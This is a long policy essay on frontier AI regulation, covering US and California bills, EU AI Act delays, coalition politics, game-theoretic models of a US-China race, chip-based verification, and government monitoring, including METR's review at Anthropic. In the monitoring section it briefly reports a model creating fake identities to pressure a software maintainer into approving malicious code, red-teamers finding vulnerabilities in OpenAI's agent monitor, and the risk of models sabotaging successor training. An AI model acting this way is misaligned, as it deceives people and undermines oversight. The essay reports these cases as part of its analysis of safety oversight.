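Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released that draft. According to Roll Call, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how models are developed, but not how they are used, for three years. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards.

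Two safety groups opposed the draft because it would preempt state laws, though they might have been expected to welcome most of its other provisions. Brad Carson of ARI called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed the draft, but praised its attention to catastrophic risk. The groups argue that three years is a long time in AI, and that state legislatures are the only ones in America that have passed frontier safety laws. The argument for the draft is that a modest federal law with Republican support may be worth more than a stronger one that never passes.

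Trahan seems to have moved towards the critics, since her revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws. Most of the industry wants preemption in exchange for federal rules, and it is not yet clear how many Republicans will support rules without it.

In September 2026 John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan reports that the bill would have let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model, and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Republican leaders will lose control of the Senate timetable in January, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60.

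### California's second attempt

California passed a frontier AI law only after its first attempt failed. SB 1047, a 2024 bill written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did prominent Californian Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

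Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener built SB 53 around their emphasis on transparency. The new bill dropped the duty of care, the audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 gave supporters something to build on, although a critic could say that the industry had won because the parts that would have constrained a developer were gone. New York adopted much of the law's text, and Illinois added audits. In November 2026 the review that Newsom had commissioned recommended outside testing and verified shutdown protocols, which are close to what he had vetoed two years earlier. The AI incidents of summer 2026 probably did more than SB 53 to bring these ideas back, but legislators could add them to an existing law instead of starting again. Wiener won a seat in Congress that November with Public First's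 support.

### The EU omnibus as a test of durability

Europe provides the best evidence on whether AI rules last after enactment. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a "digital omnibus", which postponed some of the Act's most important duties before they had begun. The duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Similar duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

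In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, later called for a delay to the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. The Commission proposed the omnibus that November.

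Lobbying only partly explains the delay. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, so even a company that supported the rules had reason to want more time. The Commission had wanted to link the start date to the arrival of those standards, but Parliament and the national governments insisted on fixed dates, which at least prevents slow work on standards from delaying the rules again.

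Most of the Act's core survived. Its bans on practices such as social scoring stayed in force, and the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 as planned. Legislators even used the omnibus to add a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, after an outcry over such images from xAI's chatbot Grok.

Patashnik's theory helps explain which parts survived. Developers of general-purpose models had already been subject to their duties for a year when the omnibus passed, and many had signed a code of practice and hired staff to comply with it. The high-risk duties had not begun, so thousands of companies could still save money by delaying them. Most of the people those duties would protect didn't know it, because nobody can say in advance which job applicants a faulty system will reject. A long wait between enactment and enforcement gives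 opponents a second chance to fight a law when it has the fewest defenders.

### Who is in the American coalition

Gage divides American AI politics into six factions. The four most useful to a pro-regulation coalition want different things from a bill.

The AI safety faction fears catastrophe and wants binding rules on the companies that build frontier models. The people Gage calls AI populists care more about who controls AI and who profits from it, so a bill they supported would have to address jobs and corporate power. "MAGA populists" are Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies and have turned against data centres. People who work on AI ethics influence policy but spent nothing on the elections. They have traditionally worried more about discrimination and surveillance than about models that escape.

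These groups can easily unite against a moratorium on state laws. They have more trouble agreeing on what to pass, for several reasons.

Money could divide the coalition. Public First depends heavily on funding from Anthropic, while Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI industry money "politically toxic". If Guardrails succeeds completely, it will damage Public First, its ally. Anthropic's support also lets opponents say that one company is paying for rules it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't.

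The factions also disagree about party strategy. Public First wants both parties to take up the issue, while the AI populists ran most of their campaigns to help Democrats. Each strategy makes sense separately, but a Republican who supports regulation and is still attacked by its supporters has little reason to support it again. Gage lists five Republicans whom Public First supported in the general election, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

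Hiscott and Hendrycks report that even members of the safety faction disagree about whether to persuade developers to stop making models more capable or to help the most responsible developer stay ahead. Supporters of the first approach would favor a bill that caps capabilities, while supporters of the second might oppose one that held back Anthropic more than its rivals.

Opponents of data centres may be the coalition's least reliable members, although they are its most successful. Cheaper electricity and a ban on building near homes might satisfy many of them, and neither would require any safety testing. The industry could try to split the coalition by offering both.

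The industry's side has a simpler message. Its central demand, which The Next Web (2026) calls "remarkably consistent", is for one national framework in place of state laws. In the Annenberg survey, 52 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, so a safety coalition that only defends state laws may be taking the less popular position.

### Can public anger outweigh money?

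Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that a serious incident will change the politics overnight. There is some precedent for this. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, many of them children. Congress had stalled for years on a bill to strengthen drug regulation, but within nine months of the deaths it passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That law is still the foundation of American drug regulation.

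The best recent evidence for the same view is the November votes on data centres, in which voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. But these measures had two advantages that a federal safety law lacks. Voters decided directly, so the measures faced one hurdle instead of five, and people living near a planned data centre knew they would have to live with its downsides.

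AI incidents have so far had less effect on Congress. The summer's attack on Hugging Face made headlines, but it left no grieving families to testify. Several strong bills, the White House accord and an FTC investigation followed, but Congress had not passed a statute by early December. The 1938 law took nine months, so the delay doesn't yet prove that the anger has failed to produce one.

Public anger also helps to pass laws more than it helps to keep them. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem, demands action, learns what the solution costs and loses interest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened company audits after the Enron scandal, passed the Senate 99 to 0 in 2002. Eight years later Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from one of its most expensive requirements. In 2025 the House voted to abolish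 the board that the Act had created to inspect auditors, in an early version of the same budget bill that contained the AI moratorium. The board survived because the Senate's procedural adviser ruled that its abolition didn't belong in a budget bill.

Public anger can outweigh money for a few months. A coalition that wants to keep what it wins has to use those months to create a funded agency and duties that start soon, rather than pass a law that takes effect long after the anger has faded.

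### Indicators of a weak coalition

- Opponents put a repeal into a bill that has to pass. Legislators introduce hopeless repeal bills all the time, but attaching one to the budget means party leaders are willing to help.
- The start date moves more than once. Europe's first postponement had a reasonable excuse in the missing standards. A second one, shortly before December 2027, would suggest that the high-risk rules have no effective defenders.
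- The regulator's budget shrinks in relation to its work. A budget that stays the same while the number of frontier models doubles is a cut of half per model.
- Posts stay empty. The Federal Election Commission needs four members to open an investigation and fell below that number in 2025, so it lost much of its power without any change in the law.
- Sponsors, votes and campaign messages come from one party. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), by an advocacy group that wants Democrats to campaign on the issue, counted 136 federal and state governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, nearly all from Democrats and their allies. Voters had not sorted themselves in the same way by October, when few told the Associated Press that either party had an advantage on AI.

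A law passed with only one party's support can last. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, passed in 2010 without a Republican vote and survived dozens of attempts at repeal. By 2017, when Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency, millions of people had insurance they knew they would lose if the law were repealed. It will be harder to find such defenders for an AI safety law, because the people it saves from an attack will probably never know that it saved them.

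## Whether states can hold to limits together

A country that passes a strong AI law, funds its regulator and defends both through several elections might still control only the developers it can reach. In the earlier example, the regulator stops the release of a model that can break into hospital networks. Six months later, a developer abroad releases a model with the same ability. If that developer publishes the model's files, criminals can run it anywhere, including in the country that banned the first one.

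The ban would still have given hospitals six months to repair the weaknesses that the first model found. How much a country can achieve alone depends largely on how far ahead its developers are. An American limit would bind most of the leading developers for a while, but a Portuguese limit would bind almost no developers.

### What one country can do alone

A large market such as the EU can keep unsafe models off sale, but it can't stop a foreign developer from training them or selling them elsewhere. Countries that control the supply of chips can also restrict development abroad. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies make the essential parts. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory those processors need.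 The United States has used this concentration since 2022 to restrict chip exports to China. A country can also regulate computing power that foreigners rent. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

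Export controls can slow a rival but give it no reason to slow down voluntarily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire because the rival builds its own chip industry sooner. The controls may also persuade the rival that the other side wants to win the race, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

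Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each government would gain by breaking it. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one side in two games. "Pacing" means keeping AI development slow enough to make it safe.

| Own choice | Other side paces | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, racing yields a payoff of 3 whatever the other side does. If the other side paces with probability *p*, pacing yields 4*p* on average, so it is the better choice when *p* is above 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing still yields 4*p*, but racing yields 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Pacing would be better only if *p* were above 1.5, which is impossible, so a government would race even if it were certain that its rival was pacing.

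Landemore and Tang think the real race is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to do the same. They argue that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it "might ruin everyone, the leader included". They want a global citizens' assembly to act as a trusted witness. They also argue that American companies are racing each other within the race between America and China, so an agreement with China would remove a main argument against regulation at home. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats the race as a problem of trust, because of the dangers of superintelligence.

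The best case for the dilemma comes from a model that allows for both games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to build it gains *A* and the other gains *B*. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers risks such as war or losing control of the AI. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

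(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the left side is 2. Each country expects 6 if neither accelerates. If *c* is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, it expects only 5, so neither country has a reason to accelerate if the other does not.

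The dilemma is therefore most plausible when the winner gains a great deal and leaders think the danger is small. Military AI may meet both conditions. A system that could disable a rival's defences would make *A* − *B* very large, and a president who doubted that AI could escape control would put *c* close to zero. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, argues that the US and China would both be safer with restraint, but each speeds up for fear of the other.

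Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, estimate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for governments to stop racing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give two thresholds for two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, under the lower of the two levels of uncertainty they plot. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good, both countries race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each stops even if the other carries on. Between these thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each does better to stop only if the other stops too. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

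Anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will put the harm far above these thresholds, but governments act on their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing and cite polls, expert statements and summits. Those are weak evidence of what a head of government would do when a rival seemed close to winning. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

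### What evidence would tell the games apart

Two governments that distrust each other will race whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so the race is little evidence of which game they are in. Public statements don't help much either. In early November 2026, President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Both a leader in a stag hunt and one who planned to cheat would say that.

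A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma differ in how a government responds when it learns that its rival has slowed down. Suppose American intelligence discovered that China had stopped a large training run for safety reasons. If Washington then slowed down too, that would be good evidence for a stag hunt. If it instead saw a chance to extend its lead, a prisoner's dilemma would describe the situation better.

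A government's willingness to be inspected is also evidence of whether it intends to keep to limits. In a stag hunt, a government gains by proving that it is pacing, because its rival is then more likely to pace too, whereas a government that intends to cheat wants inspectors only in the other country. Leaders also show how dangerous they think haste is when they accept safety delays in their own military projects, where no voter or competitor is watching.

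Countries can differ on whether they want limits, and their preferences can change over time. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is clearly ahead may prefer to pause, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it.

### How verification changes the game

In the stag hunt, a government that gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of pacing will race, because racing is worth 3 and pacing is worth only 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Suppose inspectors would catch a racing rival half the time, early enough for the government to start racing too and get 3 instead of 0. Pacing is then worth 2.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, the same as racing. If inspectors would catch the rival 90 per cent of the time, pacing is worth about 3.5. The government would then need to be only about 23 per cent confident that its rival will pace, compared with 75 per cent without inspectors.

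In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone is useless because each side wants to race even if the other paces. But verification also lets each side respond to cheating. If a cheat gets 5 when undetected and 3 when its rival finds out and races too, a detection rate above 50 per cent brings its average payoff below the 4 it would get if both sides paced. Good inspections backed by a credible response can therefore turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. People who disagree about which game describes the world can still agree that verification is worth building.

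Both calculations assume that states detect cheating early enough to respond. If AI speeds up its own development, a state that cheats might gain an unbeatable lead in the months between the first sign of cheating and the response.

### What inspectors can check

Most proposals work by tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three parts. Inspectors have to stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored data centres, and find any chips a country has hidden.

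Monitoring known data centres and tracking new chips both seem achievable. Inspectors can watch a known data centre with cameras and power meters, and can shut it down if they still have doubts. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require countries to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them.

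Hidden chips are the weak point in monitoring. AI chips are usually counted in units of Nvidia's widely used H100. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from Epoch AI's data that about a million of the world's 20 million leading AI chips have no known owner. They could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a country that tried to hide them.

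Such a site would be a serious problem. The California and New York laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to reach it, and 100,000 would take about a month. Smaller sites will matter more as developers need less computing to achieve the same ability.

Finding the chips doesn't tell inspectors what the chips are being used for. The table summarises how ready the verification methods are, based mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten, Ansari, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

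| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data centre here? | Satellite images | Works above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding it |
| Are chips entering or leaving? | Jointly monitored gates and cameras | Feasible within two years |
| Is somebody training a model? | Software that recognises training from power and network use | 95 per cent accurate with cooperative operators, untested against evasion |
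| How much computing has each chip done? | A meter built into the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread widely |
| Is somebody doing forbidden research? | Review of code and training data | Some methods not ready, and nearly all relevant chip clusters need monitoring |

The last row matters most for recursive self-improvement, because AI systems can do research by running existing models, which takes relatively few chips.

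Rivals also need equipment they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic in and out of a data centre, so that neither side has to trust chips the other controls. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that reruns computations to check what a developer has declared. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its verification methods and publish the results, including failures. Both companies want to show that verification is possible, so the published failures will be particularly useful.

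Ansari argues that the equipment need not be tamper-proof. International nuclear inspectors rely on seals that reveal tampering, and chips could work similarly. Remote off switches would be harder to agree on, because they would give chip-making countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's data centres.

### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows what inspectors can achieve. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

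Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. According to the US government, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, failed to change Russia's mind and left the treaty in 2019. The treaty worked while inspectors were on site, but failed once each side had to rely on its own intelligence and the two had no agreed response to a violation.

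The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme's existence only in 1992. Countries later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose trade secrets.

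President Nixon had ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, so the Soviet expansion looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which one side exploited the other's restraint. But some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were still making weapons in secret. The expansion therefore also fits a stag hunt, in which a side that would rather cooperate defects because it wrongly expects the other to defect. Inspections could have corrected the officials' belief.

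Frontier AI currently has something in common with both missiles and biology. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is easier to find than a missile, but researchers can work on better training methods in an ordinary office. As developers need less computing power, AI will become harder to monitor, like biology, so an inspection system would be easier to set up now than in ten years.

### What governments have agreed and proposed

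The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's members, and had not taken effect at the end of 2025.

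Even if the convention came into force, it would do little to slow an AI race. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. For private companies not acting on a government's behalf, each country can apply the convention's rules or take other measures. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover defence. It has no inspectors, and China has not signed it.

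Britain wants an agreement that includes both America and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham first offered the country as an "honest broker" in September 2026. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails.

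1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become the start of a verification system, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first. Britain's own AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which should show how specific the compact could be. Burnham has not proposed a penalty for breaking the compact, and G20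 declarations are not legally binding.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Common standards are easier for companies to follow, but if the G20 talks drag on, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a law. A country that already inspects its own developers can also show others that inspection works.

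American opposition to regulation makes a binding agreement unlikely for now. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). China officially favours more international governance, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has since published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That may mean Chinese leaders now see more danger in a race, but the essay does not commit them to anything, and China has not offered to open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

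The two governments do have a dialogue on AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. These small technical steps need much less trust than a treaty, and would test whether either side is willing to accept monitoring.

### Keeping secret diplomacy under parliamentary control

Governments will probably negotiate any serious agreement partly in secret. They can't publish how they would detect hidden data centres, and few leaders will discuss concessions in front of their opponents. Officials could then settle the pace of AI without consulting the public's elected representatives.

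How much say legislators have over an international agreement depends on its legal form. A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, but presidents make many agreements without a vote. In Britain the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can block ratification for as long as it keeps objecting. That rule doesn't apply to political declarations, so ministers could sign the Manchester Compact without giving Parliament a vote.

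In 1961 Congress barred presidents from committing the United States to limit its weapons except by treaty or statute. Henry Kissinger negotiated much of the first agreement on Soviet and American missiles through a secret channel, but the Nixon administration still had to submit it to Congress, which approved it in 1972. Legislatures could adopt a similar rule for AI before any talks on AI limits begin.

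They could also demand that governments publish every duty an agreement creates and keep only inspection methods and intelligence secret. A committee of legislators with security clearance could review the secret parts. Legislators would often get another vote on inspection, because a government usually needs a domestic law to let foreign inspectors into private companies. Congress passed such a law in 1998 to allow inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

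A treaty can also restrict later voters, who may want a faster or slower pace than their predecessors did. The missile treaty allowed either side to leave after six months' notice. With AI, other members may lose the race in six months, but a treaty with no exit would take the decision away from later voters.

### Indicators of a failing international coalition

- Governments sign but don't ratify. A long delay in one country may have domestic causes, but delays in most of them suggest that the agreement was mainly for show.
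- The number of chips that factories have made grows faster than the number inspectors can locate. Some loss is normal, so the trend matters more than the total.
- A member delays inspections or moves its most advanced work to sites it calls military.
- Members find a violation and only hold meetings about it. The cheat then learns that detection costs nothing, which removes most of verification's value in a prisoner's dilemma.
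- A government weakens its own rules because a rival is supposedly racing, but shows no evidence to its legislators or to the other members.
- Members never lower the agreed limit on computing power, so all of them can comply while the risk grows.
- Declarations become vaguer as more countries sign them. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI and had American, British and Chinese support. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a much broader text that said little about such harm.

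## Whether public authorities can see what they are meant to control

A government can't show other countries that its developers are keeping to a limit if it doesn't know what they are doing. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments needed their own capacity to continuously measure what AI systems could do and what effects they had, so that legislators could anticipate dangerous abilities.

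Several of their suggestions relied on public material, such as research papers and scores on published tests. That suited a field where companies published much of their work. Frontier developers now use their best models internally before outsiders hear of them, so a public body also has to see inside the companies.

In the hospital example, an agency would want to know that the developer was training such a model and that the model could break into networks. It would also want to know whether the company's staff were already using the model and whether the model had ever attacked anything on its own initiative. The agency could not learn all of this from a single source.

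### Training runs and capabilities

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which leave traces in sales records, cloud contracts and electricity bills. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. A year later the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the rule never took effect.

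A regulator can use such records to identify whom to question, but can learn little from them about what the chips are doing, because a company can train a model and serve its customers in the same building.

Authorities can most easily learn what a model can do from its developer, which usually publishes a "system card" describing the model's tests and sometimes a longer report on its risks. Developers know their models best, but they choose what to include, and what they disclose can be true but too vague to be useful. For example, OpenAI said it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. That description excludes almost no possible source of data, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data.

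Even a detailed document can rest on weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

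Public bodies can also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The institute depends on developers' cooperation, as does the American centre, CAISI, whose testing Kornbluh criticises as both secret and voluntary. Only the European Commission can require developers to give it access.

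A government test can reveal behaviour that the developer didn't know about, but it can also go wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that during one of the British institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anyone can test a model without permission if its files are free to download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as done without any company's involvement, and those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. So evaluators have the least access to unreleased models, which a regulator could still stop, and the most access to models that can no longer be recalled.

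### Behaviour before release, and what has gone wrong

Outside testers have usually seen a model shortly before release, when its developer may have been using it for months. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because it arose much earlier in development (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Apollo adds that a model could do serious damage inside the company before outsiders test it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model doesn't cover.

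An outside auditor can check those procedures by comparing the company's records with a standard, as Illinois will require every year from 2028. This works well for documented matters, such as whether managers approved a release as their framework requires. An auditor is much less likely to discover what a model did months before the visit, especially if nobody at the company noticed it at the time. Embedded evaluators have a better chance because they can see work in progress.

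Incident reports have the same weakness as audits, because a developer can't report what it hasn't detected. In October 2026 METR's *Updates* described a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified that. A METR employee had found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March.

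Some governments are still working out what companies have to report. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the British AI minister which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether they were adequate (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Britain has no statute on frontier models, so any duty to report would have to come from general laws, such as those on data breaches.

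Employees may know about problems that the monitoring missed or that managers would rather not report. The EU AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general about catastrophic risks, but only if they are responsible for handling critical safety risks. It may not protect an engineer in another department or an embedded evaluator, who isn't an employee.

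Speaking up can also cost employees money. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic's stock market listing is making hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. Someone with that much company stock has a financial reason to leave it to a colleague to call the regulator.

### Staff and money

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what 36 people could do. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to study mainly one question at one company. If everyone in the EU unit did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could complete about 57 such studies a year, or nearly five per developer with a dozen frontier developers to watch.

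A staff of 36 is small but might be enough, provided they are as skilled as METR's and companies don't keep them waiting. In practice, they also have to write guidance, negotiate access and deal with companies' lawyers.

The American centre, CAISI, is worse off. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year and drug oversight at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at $2.1 billion, which is 210 times as much. Both figures look plausible, since Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre's predecessor in 2024 and the FDA's drug programme has cost a little over $2 billion a year in recent years. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the FDA oversees thousands of products and factories while CAISI deals with a small number of developers.

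In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to fund CAISSI for seven years. Money for monitoring is therefore available, but much of it goes to METR, which any developer can turn away. Britain began more generously, with £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

More funding can't quickly increase the number of people who understand frontier models, and developers want to hire the same people. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Onwurah raised a similar concern about the chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, who was keeping that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic. A regulator that refused to employ anyone with industry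 ties would avoid such conflicts but might struggle to find enough experts.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units used to measure model usage. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that six METR evaluators were getting access comparable to an employee's and that the company could not veto their publications (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

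Anthropic could still decline individual requests for information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not test the unreleased models, and had not asked to, so it relied on the company's own scores for them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split, so outsiders can't tell whether the answer would have been embarrassing.

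Even so, METR learned something that Anthropic's public documents did not disclose. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

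The public wording was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a legislator who read it would probably have assumed a wider margin. Only someone with both versions could see the difference, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to a company's internal reports as well as its models.

METR was much freer to state its conclusions than to show its evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR had to leave out key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it, but readers still have to take its estimate of the acceleration on trust.

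Earlier redactions had caused less trouble. In October 2025, METR judged those in an Anthropic report on sabotage risks "justified on balance" (METR, 2025). The change may be due more to the reports' subject than to Anthropic's attitude. Evidence about sabotage is of limited use to competitors, but evidence about how a company is speeding up its research might help them do the same. If so, redactions will be heaviest in evidence about recursive self-improvement, which the public has some of the strongest reasons to want.

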